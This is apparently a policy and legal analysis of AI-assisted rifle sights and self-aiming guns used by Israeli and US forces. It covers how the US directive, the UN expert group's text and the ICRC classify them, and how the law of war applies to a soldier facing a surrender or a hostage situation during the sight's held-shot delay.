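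Other Israeli officials have put more emphasis on drones. An unnamed defence official told AFP, in a report that Dawn published, that the sight helps soldiers intercept the many drones Hamas uses and turns any soldier, "even a blind soldier", into a sniper. The official was obviously joking about marksmanship, but a soldier also needs to see the target to check who it is.

The Israeli military's announcement has a similar problem. It credits the sight with identifying "the enemy within seconds", but the software probably finds a person within seconds and leaves the soldier to decide whether that person is an enemy. Soldiers who hear the military's claim in training may trust the box on the display too much.

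These accounts are good evidence that Israeli soldiers took the sight into combat against people, but poor evidence of what happened next, because they come from the army, the maker, a favourable press report and a critic who partly relies on the maker's posts. There seems to be no public count of the people shot with the sight, and no public investigation of a wrongful shot. It is also unclear how often soldiers used the computer, since they can fire without it and would want to when fighting at close range inside buildings. We can therefore learn very little from Gaza about whether the sight makes wrongful shootings more or less common.

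### Remote-controlled mounts and the gun in Hebron

In July 2020 Smart Shooter unveiled the SMASH Hopper, a 15-kilogram mount that lets someone fire an assault rifle from a safe distance. It has day and night cameras and detects targets automatically, according to Lappin's *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station*. Users can put it on a tripod, a mast, a light vehicle or a robot.

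Israel is buying more of them, mainly because of drones on its northern border. In May 2026 its defence ministry agreed to pay NIS 6.7 million, with options that could raise the total to NIS 14.6 million, according to The Jerusalem Post. Defence Blog's *Israel buys more Smart Shooter's AI-guided weapon station* (2026) reported a further contract in June, worth up to $2.5 million. US forces can also order the Hopper through the drone task force's marketplace.

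The operator of a remote mount is out of danger, so there is less pressure to fire first and possibly more time to look. But the operator sees the scene only through the cameras, and may miss a shout or a movement just outside the picture.

In September 2022 the Israeli army put a remote-controlled Smart Shooter system over a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank where soldiers and protesters often clash. The system can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, according to a Haaretz report reproduced in AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*. The army said it was examining the system for crowd dispersal, would use only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot, and would not fire live rounds.

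By that autumn the army had placed two similar turrets on a guard tower over the Al Arub refugee camp, according to the Associated Press report *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (Los Angeles Times, 2022). Soldiers inside the tower select a target and press a button to fire. Mor said there was always "a man in the loop making the decision regarding the legitimate target", and that soldiers can follow one person in a crowd and lock the turret onto a particular part of the body. The army said this lets soldiers aim at "less sensitive" areas and avoid hitting bystanders.

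Residents gave a quite different account, telling the Los Angeles Times that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas and fired without warning. Kamel abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, called the gun "even faster than the soldiers". In Hebron, the activist Issa Amro worried that a malfunction could hurt many people on a busy street, and objected that Israel's arms industry was using Palestinians for experiments and training.

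Both accounts could be true. The army and the maker mostly talk about accuracy. That matters for sponge-tipped bullets, which can kill, as Dror Sadot of the Israeli rights group B'Tselem pointed out. It matters much less for tear gas, which drifts into homes however well the soldier aims. The residents mainly complain about how readily soldiers fire, which a better tracker doesn't change. Neither report gives injury figures from before and after the installation, so it is hard to tell whether the turrets made anyone safer.

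Outside observers also disagreed. Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch saw a slide towards "digital dehumanization". Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who worked at a Washington think tank, thought automated systems could reduce violence because they have better aim and no emotions. But he also warned that, without international norms, armies would eventually equip such systems to kill.

The hardware is already close to that of a lethal remote-controlled weapon. Smart Shooter designed the Hopper for an assault rifle two years before the Hebron installation, and the Haaretz report mentions a separate system in Gaza that fires live ammunition by remote control. The army's choice of ammunition kept the Hebron gun from being lethal by design.

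### Bullfrog, a gun that aims itself

On a rifle with a SMASH sight, the soldier still has to move the barrel onto the mark. Bullfrog, a 300-pound robotic mount from the Texas firm Allen Control Systems, detects drones, tracks them and points a standard machine gun at them by itself. The US Marine Corps selected it in July 2026, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026), and the US Army and Navy already use it. TechSpot reports that the first Marine Corps contract, for a prototype, is worth $6.2 million.

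The marines will add the Bullfrog gun to a pair of light vehicles that now rely mostly on jamming. The gun is attractive because it is cheap to use. The maker claims it can shoot down a drone for as little as $10, while some of the interceptor missiles that US forces have fired at $35,000 Iranian drones cost around $4 million each. Bullfrog has a range of about 800 metres, so it can replace those missiles only at the very end of a drone's flight.

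Descriptions of the operator's role conflict. Mathews (2025) reports in *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round* that a person presses a button to fire, and that the company argues humans remain in full control because it automates only the aiming. TechSpot likewise describes software that presents a target to an operator for approval. In *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*, Eric B mentions autonomous and semi-autonomous modes but says a human authorises every engagement. However, in the Janes article *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, Sengupta calls the system "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop", which would mean there is no approval step.

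The accounts that describe an approval step are probably right about current US use, since they are more specific and agree with each other. Janes may be describing what the machine can do. On this reading, the operator no longer searches, tracks or aims, but looks at a target the software has found and decides whether to fire.

It is less clear how much each approval covers. The gun fires up to 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second, so nobody approves individual rounds. Bullfrog shot down seven drones in one scenario at an army exercise, according to the maker's account in Defense and Munitions. The account leaves open whether the operator approved an attack on each drone separately or on the group as a whole. A single approval for the group would let the software choose the order and timing of the attacks.

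Bullfrog's maker sells it as a defence against drones, but TechSpot notes that the company's own promotional video shows it switching to targets on the ground. The video suggests that the tracking works on more than drones, but it doesn't establish how any army will use the gun.

Removing the need for the operator's approval would take little new engineering. In a remark to Wired quoted by Futurism, the company's chief strategy officer, Brice Cooper, said that the system is already "fully autonomous-capable" and that the company is waiting for the government to decide what it needs.

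## Do the rules on autonomous weapons cover them?

The rules on autonomous weapons mostly don't cover rifles with AI-assisted sights. Governments and campaigners generally define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A soldier with a SMASH sight chooses the target with the lock-on and has to pull the trigger, so the rifle falls outside nearly every such definition. The exact wording still matters, because an army could use some of the more automatic modes in Smart Shooter's patent or put similar software on a motorized mount.

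### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

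The directive then lists jobs that software can do without making a weapon autonomous. They include tracking and identifying potential targets, "cuing potential targets to operators" and "timing of when to fire", provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select the target. This list closely matches what SMASH does, so the rifle is semi-autonomous even with its gated trigger.

Under the US definition, whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends mainly on whether it selects targets itself, since both kinds can engage them. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". A box on the display only marks a possible target, so the selection happens when the soldier locks on.

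It is less clear how much thought the soldier's choice must involve. A soldier who locks on to every box within half a second has formally selected each target. The main protection against this is the directive's general requirement for appropriate human judgment, which doesn't set a minimum amount of thought.

The directive also excludes "unguided munitions", which include rifle bullets. This exclusion more plausibly concerns the ammunition and not the weapon that fires it. If it exempted rifles because of their bullets, it would also exempt a robotic machine gun that picks its own targets, because that gun fires the same kind of bullet.

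An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A purely semi-autonomous weapon needs neither approval, although the Pentagon must document why the weapon is exempt. The armed forces must still test it realistically and train its users, and its interface must be easy to understand, for instance by clearly showing which actions are the operator's and which are the system's.

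One of these remaining duties applies directly to the held-shot interval. A weapon must complete an engagement within a timeframe consistent with the operator's intentions; otherwise it must break off the engagement or obtain further input. A soldier who keeps squeezing the trigger during a long wait is arguably giving fresh input throughout. But an army that wants to rely on that argument should probably check that soldiers do reconsider the target while they wait.

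The approval rules treat drones and people differently. An autonomous gun that defends a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks does not need the senior review if an operator supervises it and it attacks only equipment. Bullfrog, the self-aiming machine gun that the Marine Corps is buying, could fit this exemption when it shoots at drones, even in a fully autonomous mode. Using that mode against people would require the review.

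These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text seems to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the one to apply.

Political pressure probably favours fewer restrictions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic earlier in the year, after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Looser approval rules would hardly affect a rifle sight, which already needs no senior review.

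Other proposed changes could affect it more. Just Security calls for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse the directive's categories. CSIS proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon treat the software "kill chain", from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The program that draws the boxes might then need its own assessment, whichever rifle it is used with. It still wouldn't be autonomous as long as a soldier selected the target.

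### The ATLAS dispute

The word "engage" proved important in a notice the US Army issued in February 2019. The notice invited companies to discuss the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS, which would help the crews of ground combat vehicles find and shoot at targets. The Army said it wanted combat vehicles to be able to "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than with the manual process.

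The news site Quartz reported the plan under a headline about turning tanks into "AI-powered killing machines". The headline was understandable if the notice was read literally, because the sentence describing how the machine would find, identify and attack a target didn't mention a gunner.

The Army then added a paragraph to the notice to say that all autonomous and semi-autonomous functions remained subject to Directive 3000.09 and that the notice did not change policy. Army engineers also told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the software would only alert the gunner, who would judge whether the target was hostile and press a switch to fire.

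If ATLAS worked as the engineers described, it was semi-autonomous, and the critics had misjudged what the Army was building. But the added paragraph did little to address a narrower concern about speed. A crew that engages targets three times faster may have less time to check each one, and the directive sets no minimum time for checking. Faster detection could also give the gunner longer to look, if the Army chose to use the time saved that way.

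### What the UN expert group agreed

The main international forum is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which a group of government experts discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains elements for a possible instrument, but these are not yet binding rules.

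Paragraph 25 describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covered systems able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon had to do all three to be covered. With SMASH, the soldier selects the target and takes part in the engagement by aiming and pulling the trigger, so the rifle does not meet the conditions for selection or engagement.

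Delegations argued over this definition until the end. According to Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025), they discussed a revised version in September 2025, followed by new wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross on the weapons' critical functions. On 31 August 2026, the opening day of the last session, the chair issued further suggestions on paragraph 25 alone. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists these suggestions among the meeting's documents.

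On the final day, the chair put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, the chair said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on those tests and did not adopt them.

The Pentagon exempts a weapon from senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous weapon. By contrast, under the chair's reading of the UN text, a system that can work autonomously counts as autonomous even if the army uses it only with human approval. Bullfrog's maker calls the gun "fully autonomous-capable". If that is accurate, an approval button would not take it outside the UN definition.

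The chair also explained that a particular formation is a specific group of targets if the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have identified it. If they have only named a category, and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the system can still count as autonomous. Under the US directive, which draws nearly the same line, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not.

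This distinction matters for the sight proposed in the patent, which would lock on to another target after each shot. The table applies both definitions to several ways of using the technology.

| Configuration | US directive | UN expert group's text |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle; soldier locks on and holds the trigger | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Rifle; software picks the next target within a squad the soldier has chosen | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside |
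| Rifle; software picks whichever person is nearest, soldier aims and holds the trigger | Arguable | Arguable |
| Motorised gun with an autonomous mode; operator approves each target | Depends on whether the army intends to use the autonomous mode | Inside |

The third configuration is hard to classify because the software chooses the person while the soldier still controls the rifle. A soldier who looks at the new target and then pulls the trigger has arguably adopted the software's choice. That argument would be much weaker if the soldier could hold the trigger down while the rifle fired at a series of people as the barrel crossed them.

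It is also unclear whether "capable" covers something a weapon could do only after a software update. A broad reading would include many remote-controlled guns, because they already have cameras, motors and an electronic trigger. A narrow reading would let an army keep the autonomous mode in a separate file and install it when war came. A handheld rifle is harder to include under either reading, because it can't point itself.

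Falling within the definition might not mean much for now. The text requires "control and human judgment" over weapons that meet it, using both of the terms that have divided the United States from campaigners. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also recorded that the definition is without prejudice to future understandings, so states can reopen it.

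### The Red Cross definition and its proposed ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". In its 2021 position, it added that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target and the precise time or place of the attack.

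A gated rifle meets a small part of this description because the soldier knows the target but not the exact moment of the shot. A definition based on timing alone would cover the rifle, but it would also cover an anti-aircraft shell with a proximity fuse, which explodes when its sensor detects something close by. Timing alone is therefore a poor test of autonomy, although it could justify a separate rule about how long a weapon may hold a shot.

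In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* endorsed the draft definition as "workable and principled". It also proposed banning any LAWS that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile (the set of features the software looks for) "otherwise represents one or more persons".

SMASH's detector can search for the shape of a person, at least in Ehrlich's patent design, and in that sense its target profile represents people. But the proposed ban would not cover the rifle, because it applies only to LAWS. If states copied its language into a rule about "weapons" or "AI-enabled weapons", that rule could cover the rifle. They would then have to decide whether to ban the sight even though a soldier chooses every target.

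The ICRC's main reason for the ban is that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentions wounded and surrendering fighters as well as civilians. A rifle whose user is watching the target poses less of this risk, provided the user notices a surrender in time.

A further proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and military radars. The ICRC reasons that a tank is very likely to remain a lawful target, while a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. This rule could be a problem for automatic anti-drone guns, because many of the small drones used at the front are commercial models, which are arguably military objectives only because of how they are being used. To comply, an army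 would need a way to tell a hostile quadcopter from a journalist's. A soldier with a hand-held rifle would still have to make that distinction, but under the ordinary law of war.

### The November 2026 conference

The states in the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's work. They gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to the legal news service JURIST. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a few of its 128 member states can block them.

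The United States wanted voluntary, non-binding norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already governs the technology. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had also said that AI could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes into the expert group's text at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It still wanted the text to be the basis for negotiations, and warned that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing.

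Some European governments took a different position. Britain praised the consensus report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty in its September statement. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the November conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate.

Support for negotiations had grown during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, 66 of them CCW members. In November it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The counts measure different things, so they don't show that 28 states changed their minds, but they suggest that the main obstacle is the consensus rule and the states willing to use it.

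For assisted rifles, the scope of the instrument matters more than its form. Neither a binding treaty nor a voluntary code based on the September definition would cover the ordinary SMASH sight. States that want broader coverage could reopen paragraph 25 over the next two years, but they may be reluctant to risk the one definition on which everyone has agreed.

### Should assisted weapons have rules of their own?

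There is a good practical case for leaving these weapons out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. A definition broad enough to cover a rifle sight might also cover tank gunnery computers, guided missiles and much of a warship's equipment. States that depend on such equipment would refuse to sign, or demand so many exceptions that the treaty became ineffective. A ban on machines that choose whom to kill is also easier to explain and enforce if it excludes equipment that helps soldiers hit targets they have chosen themselves.

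The opposing argument is that weapons with a person at the trigger are already in service in large numbers, while states spend most of their effort on weapons that have no person at the trigger. An army can satisfy every definition above by having a person make one selection in the process, even if that person nearly always accepts the software's suggestion. The general law of war still applies, but it sets no specific standard for how a display should present a target, how often the software may be wrong, or how long a gate may delay a shot.

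Separate UN talks on military AI could fill this gap. General Assembly resolution 80/58 provided for informal exchanges, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, sets aside autonomous weapons to focus on AI that helps people decide on the use of force. It argues that such advice can weaken human judgment, because users tend to defer to the machine and often can't see how it reached its answer.

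Most of the briefing's examples are systems used at headquarters. They include Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which draw inferences from data about people and objects, and the Maven platform, which US forces reportedly used to identify priority targets in Iran. An analyst reviewing a list of proposed targets may have time to ask for more information but can't see the targets directly. A soldier whose sight draws a box around a target can look at it but may have only seconds to decide.

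Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". This comes closer to covering the rifle than any other wording that states or campaigners have proposed. A soldier who attacks something because the software drew a box around it has arguably used AI as the basis for the decision, but one who spots and recognises a drone unaided and uses the computer only to hit it has not. Whether the moratorium applied would therefore depend on how soldiers use the sight, which would be hard for anyone outside the army to check.

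States have also made political commitments that could apply. The title of the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems is broad enough to include a rifle sight. But Human Rights Watch objects that this declaration and others like it rely on abstract language about "responsibility" and may obscure duties that states already have.

Assisted weapons could be left out of a ban and still be covered by other rules. The US directive already covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with different requirements for each. States could do the same internationally, with strict limits on machines that select their own targets and modest requirements for testing, training and displays when a person selects the target. This seems better than broadening the definition of autonomy to include assisted rifles. It would probably also be easier to negotiate, although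 Russia objects to any additional restrictions, even modest ones.

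## What does the law of war require of the person who fires?

The law of war has no special rules for a rifle with an AI-assisted sight, so a soldier who carries one has the same duties as any other soldier. The soldier must attack only lawful targets, spare anyone who is surrendering or helpless, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The sight complicates the last duty, because a person who was a lawful target when the soldier pulled the trigger may no longer be one when the computer releases the shot.

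Most of these duties come from the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), a treaty on wars between states. Britain has joined it, but the United States and Israel have not. They are bound instead by customary law, the rules that states have come to accept as law through practice. Neuman, a former head of the Israeli army's international law department, accepts in *Considering the Principle of Precautions* (2017) that custom also requires precautions, although states disagree about their exact scope.

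### From the target cue to the trigger

Articles 48 and 51 contain the rule of distinction. Article 50 requires a soldier who is unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one.

States disagree about how much doubt is needed before a person must be presumed a civilian. Britain and France declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Gaudreau (2003), in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, objects that the presumption exists to put civilians first, and would judge a person's status by conduct, location and appearance. Neuman thinks the law requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful, never absolute certainty.

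On any of these views, a target cue should not change the soldier's doubt about whether a person is a civilian, because the software can't tell civilians from fighters. The cue can still help indirectly if it shows a distant figure a few seconds earlier, because the soldier then has longer to check whether the person is armed.

Article 57 then requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and refrain from attacking if they expect the attack to cause excessive harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

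Neuman lists several things that affect how much checking is feasible, and most of them apply to a single shot. They include how likely the identification is to be wrong, how much another look would clear up, how many civilians are at risk, and whether the delay would let the target escape. A soldier who sees a figure at a window on a quiet street therefore has to look longer than one under fire from that window.

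Two rules continue to apply after a soldier pulls the trigger. Article 57 requires soldiers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that civilian harm would be excessive. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat (out of the fight through capture, surrender, wounds or sickness).

The customary version of the duty to cancel is slightly weaker, since it requires a party only to do everything feasible to stop the attack. The difference hardly matters for a soldier with a finger on the trigger, because letting go is nearly always feasible.

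### Does Article 57 bind an ordinary soldier?

Article 57 leaves room for argument about whom it binds. The duties to verify the target and choose suitable weapons fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which could mean only officers. The duty to cancel an attack is not assigned to anyone in particular.

Switzerland took the narrowest view, declaring that these duties bind only commanders at battalion or group level and above. It worried about burdening junior officers with decisions that belonged to senior ones. Gaudreau feared that this would exclude many of the people the article was meant for. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol, which Gaudreau quotes, reports that a very large majority of delegations wanted a single provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where junior officers may have to decide what happens to civilians. Switzerland later withdrew the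 reservation (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2005).

There is also a practical objection to asking every soldier to judge an attack. In a coordinated operation, a tank driver can't weigh the military value of destroying one bridge, because that value may depend on destroying all the bridges over the river. On this view, the driver should assume the planners judged the attack correctly.

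Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the ICRC, accepts the difficulty but rejects the conclusion in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. If the driver sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge, whom the planners may not have known about, the driver must at least hold fire until the civilians have left or a superior has confirmed the order. Quéguiner reads the duty to cancel as a "special and personal obligation" on every member of the armed forces. The ICRC's online casebook similarly lists it as a general duty, separate from the "additional obligations" of those who plan or decide on attacks.

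Neuman would assign the duties to whoever has the authority and practical ability to carry them out, whatever their rank. Soldiers on the ground may therefore have to verify a target themselves, if they can. This is a fairly demanding position for a former army lawyer, and it seems right.

Much of the dispute disappears when the weapon is a rifle. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", so a single shot can be an attack. A soldier who picks out a person on the display and pulls the trigger has decided upon that attack. Britain's declaration on the protocol also includes people "executing attacks" among those who have to reach decisions.

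The dispute still matters when someone else designates the target. An officer might point out a gunman, or a battle management system might send a location to the sight. The soldier may rely on that information to some extent, but must stop if the view through the sight shows it is wrong.

### A fighter surrenders during the held-shot interval

Suppose a soldier locks on to a fighter carrying a rifle 100 metres away and pulls the trigger. The computer holds the shot. A second later, the fighter drops the rifle and raises both hands.

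The soldier pulled the trigger lawfully. But Article 41 protects anyone the soldier recognises as hors de combat, and anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. The protection starts at once, according to the Case Matrix Network, a legal resource on international crimes.

*Rule of surrender in international humanitarian law* proposes a three-stage test for whether a surrender counts. First, the person must do something that clearly shows an intention to stop fighting. The ICRC gives raising both hands and throwing away a weapon as examples. Second, it must be reasonable to expect the other side to notice this, and this is the stage the sight mainly affects. Third, the person must submit unconditionally to the captor's authority. A fighter who stands still after giving up in one of these ways probably meets this requirement.

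In daylight at 100 metres, the soldier can probably see the raised hands, since the fighter is in the middle of the display. But the soldier is also trying to bring the crosshairs onto a mark, and might watch the mark more closely than the hands. At night, a dropped rifle may also be hard to see. If the soldier does notice either, letting go of the trigger should stop the shot, if the sight works as the US Army's instructors describe.

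A soldier's legal duty to a surrendering target depends on when the soldier could have noticed the surrender. Michael Cottier, a lawyer quoted by the Case Matrix Network, would judge a soldier on the information reasonably available at the time. If the computer releases the shot before anyone could have noticed the surrender and let go of the trigger, the soldier probably hasn't broken the law. Once the soldier has noticed, or should have, continuing to hold the trigger is an attack on a protected person.

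The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how often the shot would come first. With a gate of 0.10 metres and a mean wait of 1.9 seconds, the chance that the rifle fires in the next t seconds is about:

1 − exp(−t/1.9)

A soldier who needs half a second to notice the surrender and let go would be too late about 23% of the time, and one who needs a full second would be too late about 41% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but they show that reaction time matters a great deal even when the soldier does everything right.

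An ordinary rifle would have fired at the trigger pull, a second before the surrender, so the gate gives the fighter a chance to surrender. But many soldiers with ordinary rifles would still have been steadying their aim when the fighter surrendered, and if they had frozen in surprise, they would not have fired. A soldier who freezes with a gated rifle keeps holding the trigger and the computer fires, which is probably the gate's main legal risk.

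The duty to call off an attack can continue after launch if the weapon still allows it. Quéguiner describes a NATO pilot in 1999 who had launched a weapon at a radar site, noticed a church nearby, and steered the weapon into the woods, where it exploded. A gated rifle allows the soldier to call off the attack until the shot leaves the barrel, so the duty can continue after the soldier pulls the trigger.

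Article 57 fits this case slightly awkwardly because it applies to a target that is "not a military one" or that has special protection, and lawyers could argue about whether a surrendering soldier meets either description. Article 41 requires the shooter to stop either way.

The soldier's decision also doesn't have to be final, because letting go of the trigger suspends the attack and allows another look. If the fighter picks the rifle up again, the protection ends, because Article 41 covers only people who commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. Faking a surrender is a violation, but a general suspicion of tricks doesn't entitle a soldier to ignore a clear surrender.

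Wounded fighters may be at greater risk because they may give no signal. Article 41 protects people whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, and in Cottier's view they don't have to make any particular gesture if their condition is obvious. A fighter who slumps against a wall also stops moving, so the shot may come sooner.

### A fighter stands behind a hostage

The shooter in Smart Shooter's hostage advertisement still has to judge whether the shot is lawful, and the company doesn't explain how the shooter can cancel the shot.

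The hostage keeps full legal protection. Under Article 51, fighters may not use civilians as shields, but a violation by one side doesn't release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. The fighter remains a lawful target. The soldier may shoot if the expected harm to the hostage isn't excessive compared with the military advantage, and if no feasible alternative would put the hostage at less risk. Alternatives might include waiting, moving to another angle or calling a sniper.

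To extend the worked example to this case, suppose the aim point is the centre of the visible part of the fighter's head and the hostage's body begins 8 centimetres to the left. The shooter's wobble and the scatter of the ammunition are unchanged.

| When the rifle fires | Rounds that land on the hostage's side |
|---|---|
| At a random moment, with no gate | 40% |
| Aim within 0.10 m of the aim point | 16% |
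| Aim within 0.05 m of the aim point | 11% |
| Aim exactly on the aim point | 9% |

The gate makes the shot much safer for the hostage, but even with perfect aim, ammunition scatter would send about one round in eleven to the wrong side. A soldier who believes in a "guaranteed hit" would badly underestimate that risk. A commander with a trained sniper and a more precise rifle would have a good reason to use them, and Neuman thinks the duty of precautions can sometimes require the commander to do so.

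The figures in the table are also for a hostage who stands still. If the hostage sways 8 centimetres towards the aim point, half of the rounds land on the hostage's side, no matter how small the gate is. A smaller gate also makes the wait longer, giving the hostage more time to move.

Both people are visible in the sight, so the soldier can in principle see this happen and let go of the trigger. But the soldier has to watch both of them while steering onto a mark on one. The tracker follows the fighter, and it is unclear from Smart Shooter's description whether the gate stays closed if the hostage's head moves in front of the target.

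Under Article 57, the soldier must let go of the trigger as soon as it is apparent that the risk to the hostage has become excessive. The soldier must also let go if the fighter releases the hostage and surrenders. It would be sensible to decide some of this before pulling the trigger, because a soldier who has already decided to let go if the hostage moves doesn't have to weigh one life against a military advantage in a fraction of a second.

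### Accuracy and feasible precautions

Accuracy helps with the duties that concern where bullets go, but not with those that concern who the target is.

| Duty | Does better aim help? |
|---|---|
| Attack only lawful targets (Articles 48 and 51) | No, the soldier has to identify the person |
| Treat a doubtful person as a civilian (Article 50) | No |
| Spare people who are hors de combat (Article 41) | No, and waiting for the gate adds a risk |
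| Keep harm to bystanders low (Article 57) | Yes, because fewer rounds go astray |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm (Articles 51 and 57) | Yes, if the army knows the true hit rate |
| Cancel or suspend an unlawful attack (Article 57) | No, the soldier has to notice and let go |

When a soldier has chosen the wrong person, better aim makes the result worse because the shot is more likely to hit. Smart Shooter claims in its brochure that its system produces at least four times as many first-round hits as an ordinary red-dot sight. At that rate, if soldiers misidentified people equally often with both, first shots would also hit at least four times as many wrongly chosen people.

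Owning accurate sights could also change which precautions count as feasible. Quéguiner argues that the law doesn't oblige a state to buy the most precise weapons on the market, even if it can afford them. But once a state has them, its forces must use them wherever this is practically possible and would reduce civilian harm.

Other lawyers say that the law regulates what soldiers may attack and how much harm they may cause, but leaves the choice of weapon to them. Some also object that rich armies would face stricter rules than poor ones. Quéguiner replies that the rules exist to protect civilians, so an army that can take more care should not be excused from doing so because its enemy can't. The word "feasible" already allows for differences in equipment.

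Neuman takes a more flexible position, arguing that commanders don't always have to use precision weapons and can save scarce ones for later in a long war. But they may have to use a more precise weapon if it is available and would protect their own troops effectively. The scarcity argument is much weaker for a sight than for a guided missile, because firing doesn't use up the sight.

In a British platoon with one SMASH sight, whether the soldier who has it should take the shot would depend on where that soldier is. If a gunman is shooting from a crowded market and the soldier with the sight is next to the commander, the commander should probably have that soldier fire. If the soldier is on the far side of the village and the platoon is taking casualties, waiting for that soldier isn't feasible.

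Better aim can also make more shots lawful. A shot past a bystander that would be excessively risky with an ordinary rifle may be acceptable with a gated one, so soldiers might take more such shots. The overall effect on civilians is hard to predict, but they would be worse off if officers relied on an advertised hit rate of 95% and the real rate was much lower.

Faster target detection raises a similar problem. Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't "manufacture the very time pressure" it then uses to excuse skipping checks. If a platoon adopts the sight to shoot sooner, its commander shouldn't be able to plead that there was no time to check whether the person was armed. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, and it mainly concerns targeting at headquarters, but it follows naturally from the duty to do everything feasible. It wouldn't apply to a soldier who has to react quickly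 to an enemy attack.

### What a weapons review should ask

The army is responsible for finding some of these problems before it issues the sight. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Because the duty covers acquisition, Britain has to review a sight it buys abroad even if the seller's government has already done so. Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

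Unlike an ordinary telescopic sight, a gated trigger probably needs a separate review, because it changes both when the rifle fires and what the soldier must do to prevent a shot. Most importantly, the reviewer should establish whether letting go of the trigger always stops the shot, and how quickly. The reviewer should also ask what happens if somebody walks in front of the target, if the tracker switches to another person, or if the soldier has been holding the trigger for a minute.

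An army could test the surrender case fairly cheaply. Soldiers would lock on to moving dummies, some of which would drop a weapon and raise their arms at random moments during the hold. The testers would record how often the soldiers let go in time. They should repeat the test with an ordinary rifle and compare the results. SMASH's published hit rates don't measure how often soldiers stop in time.

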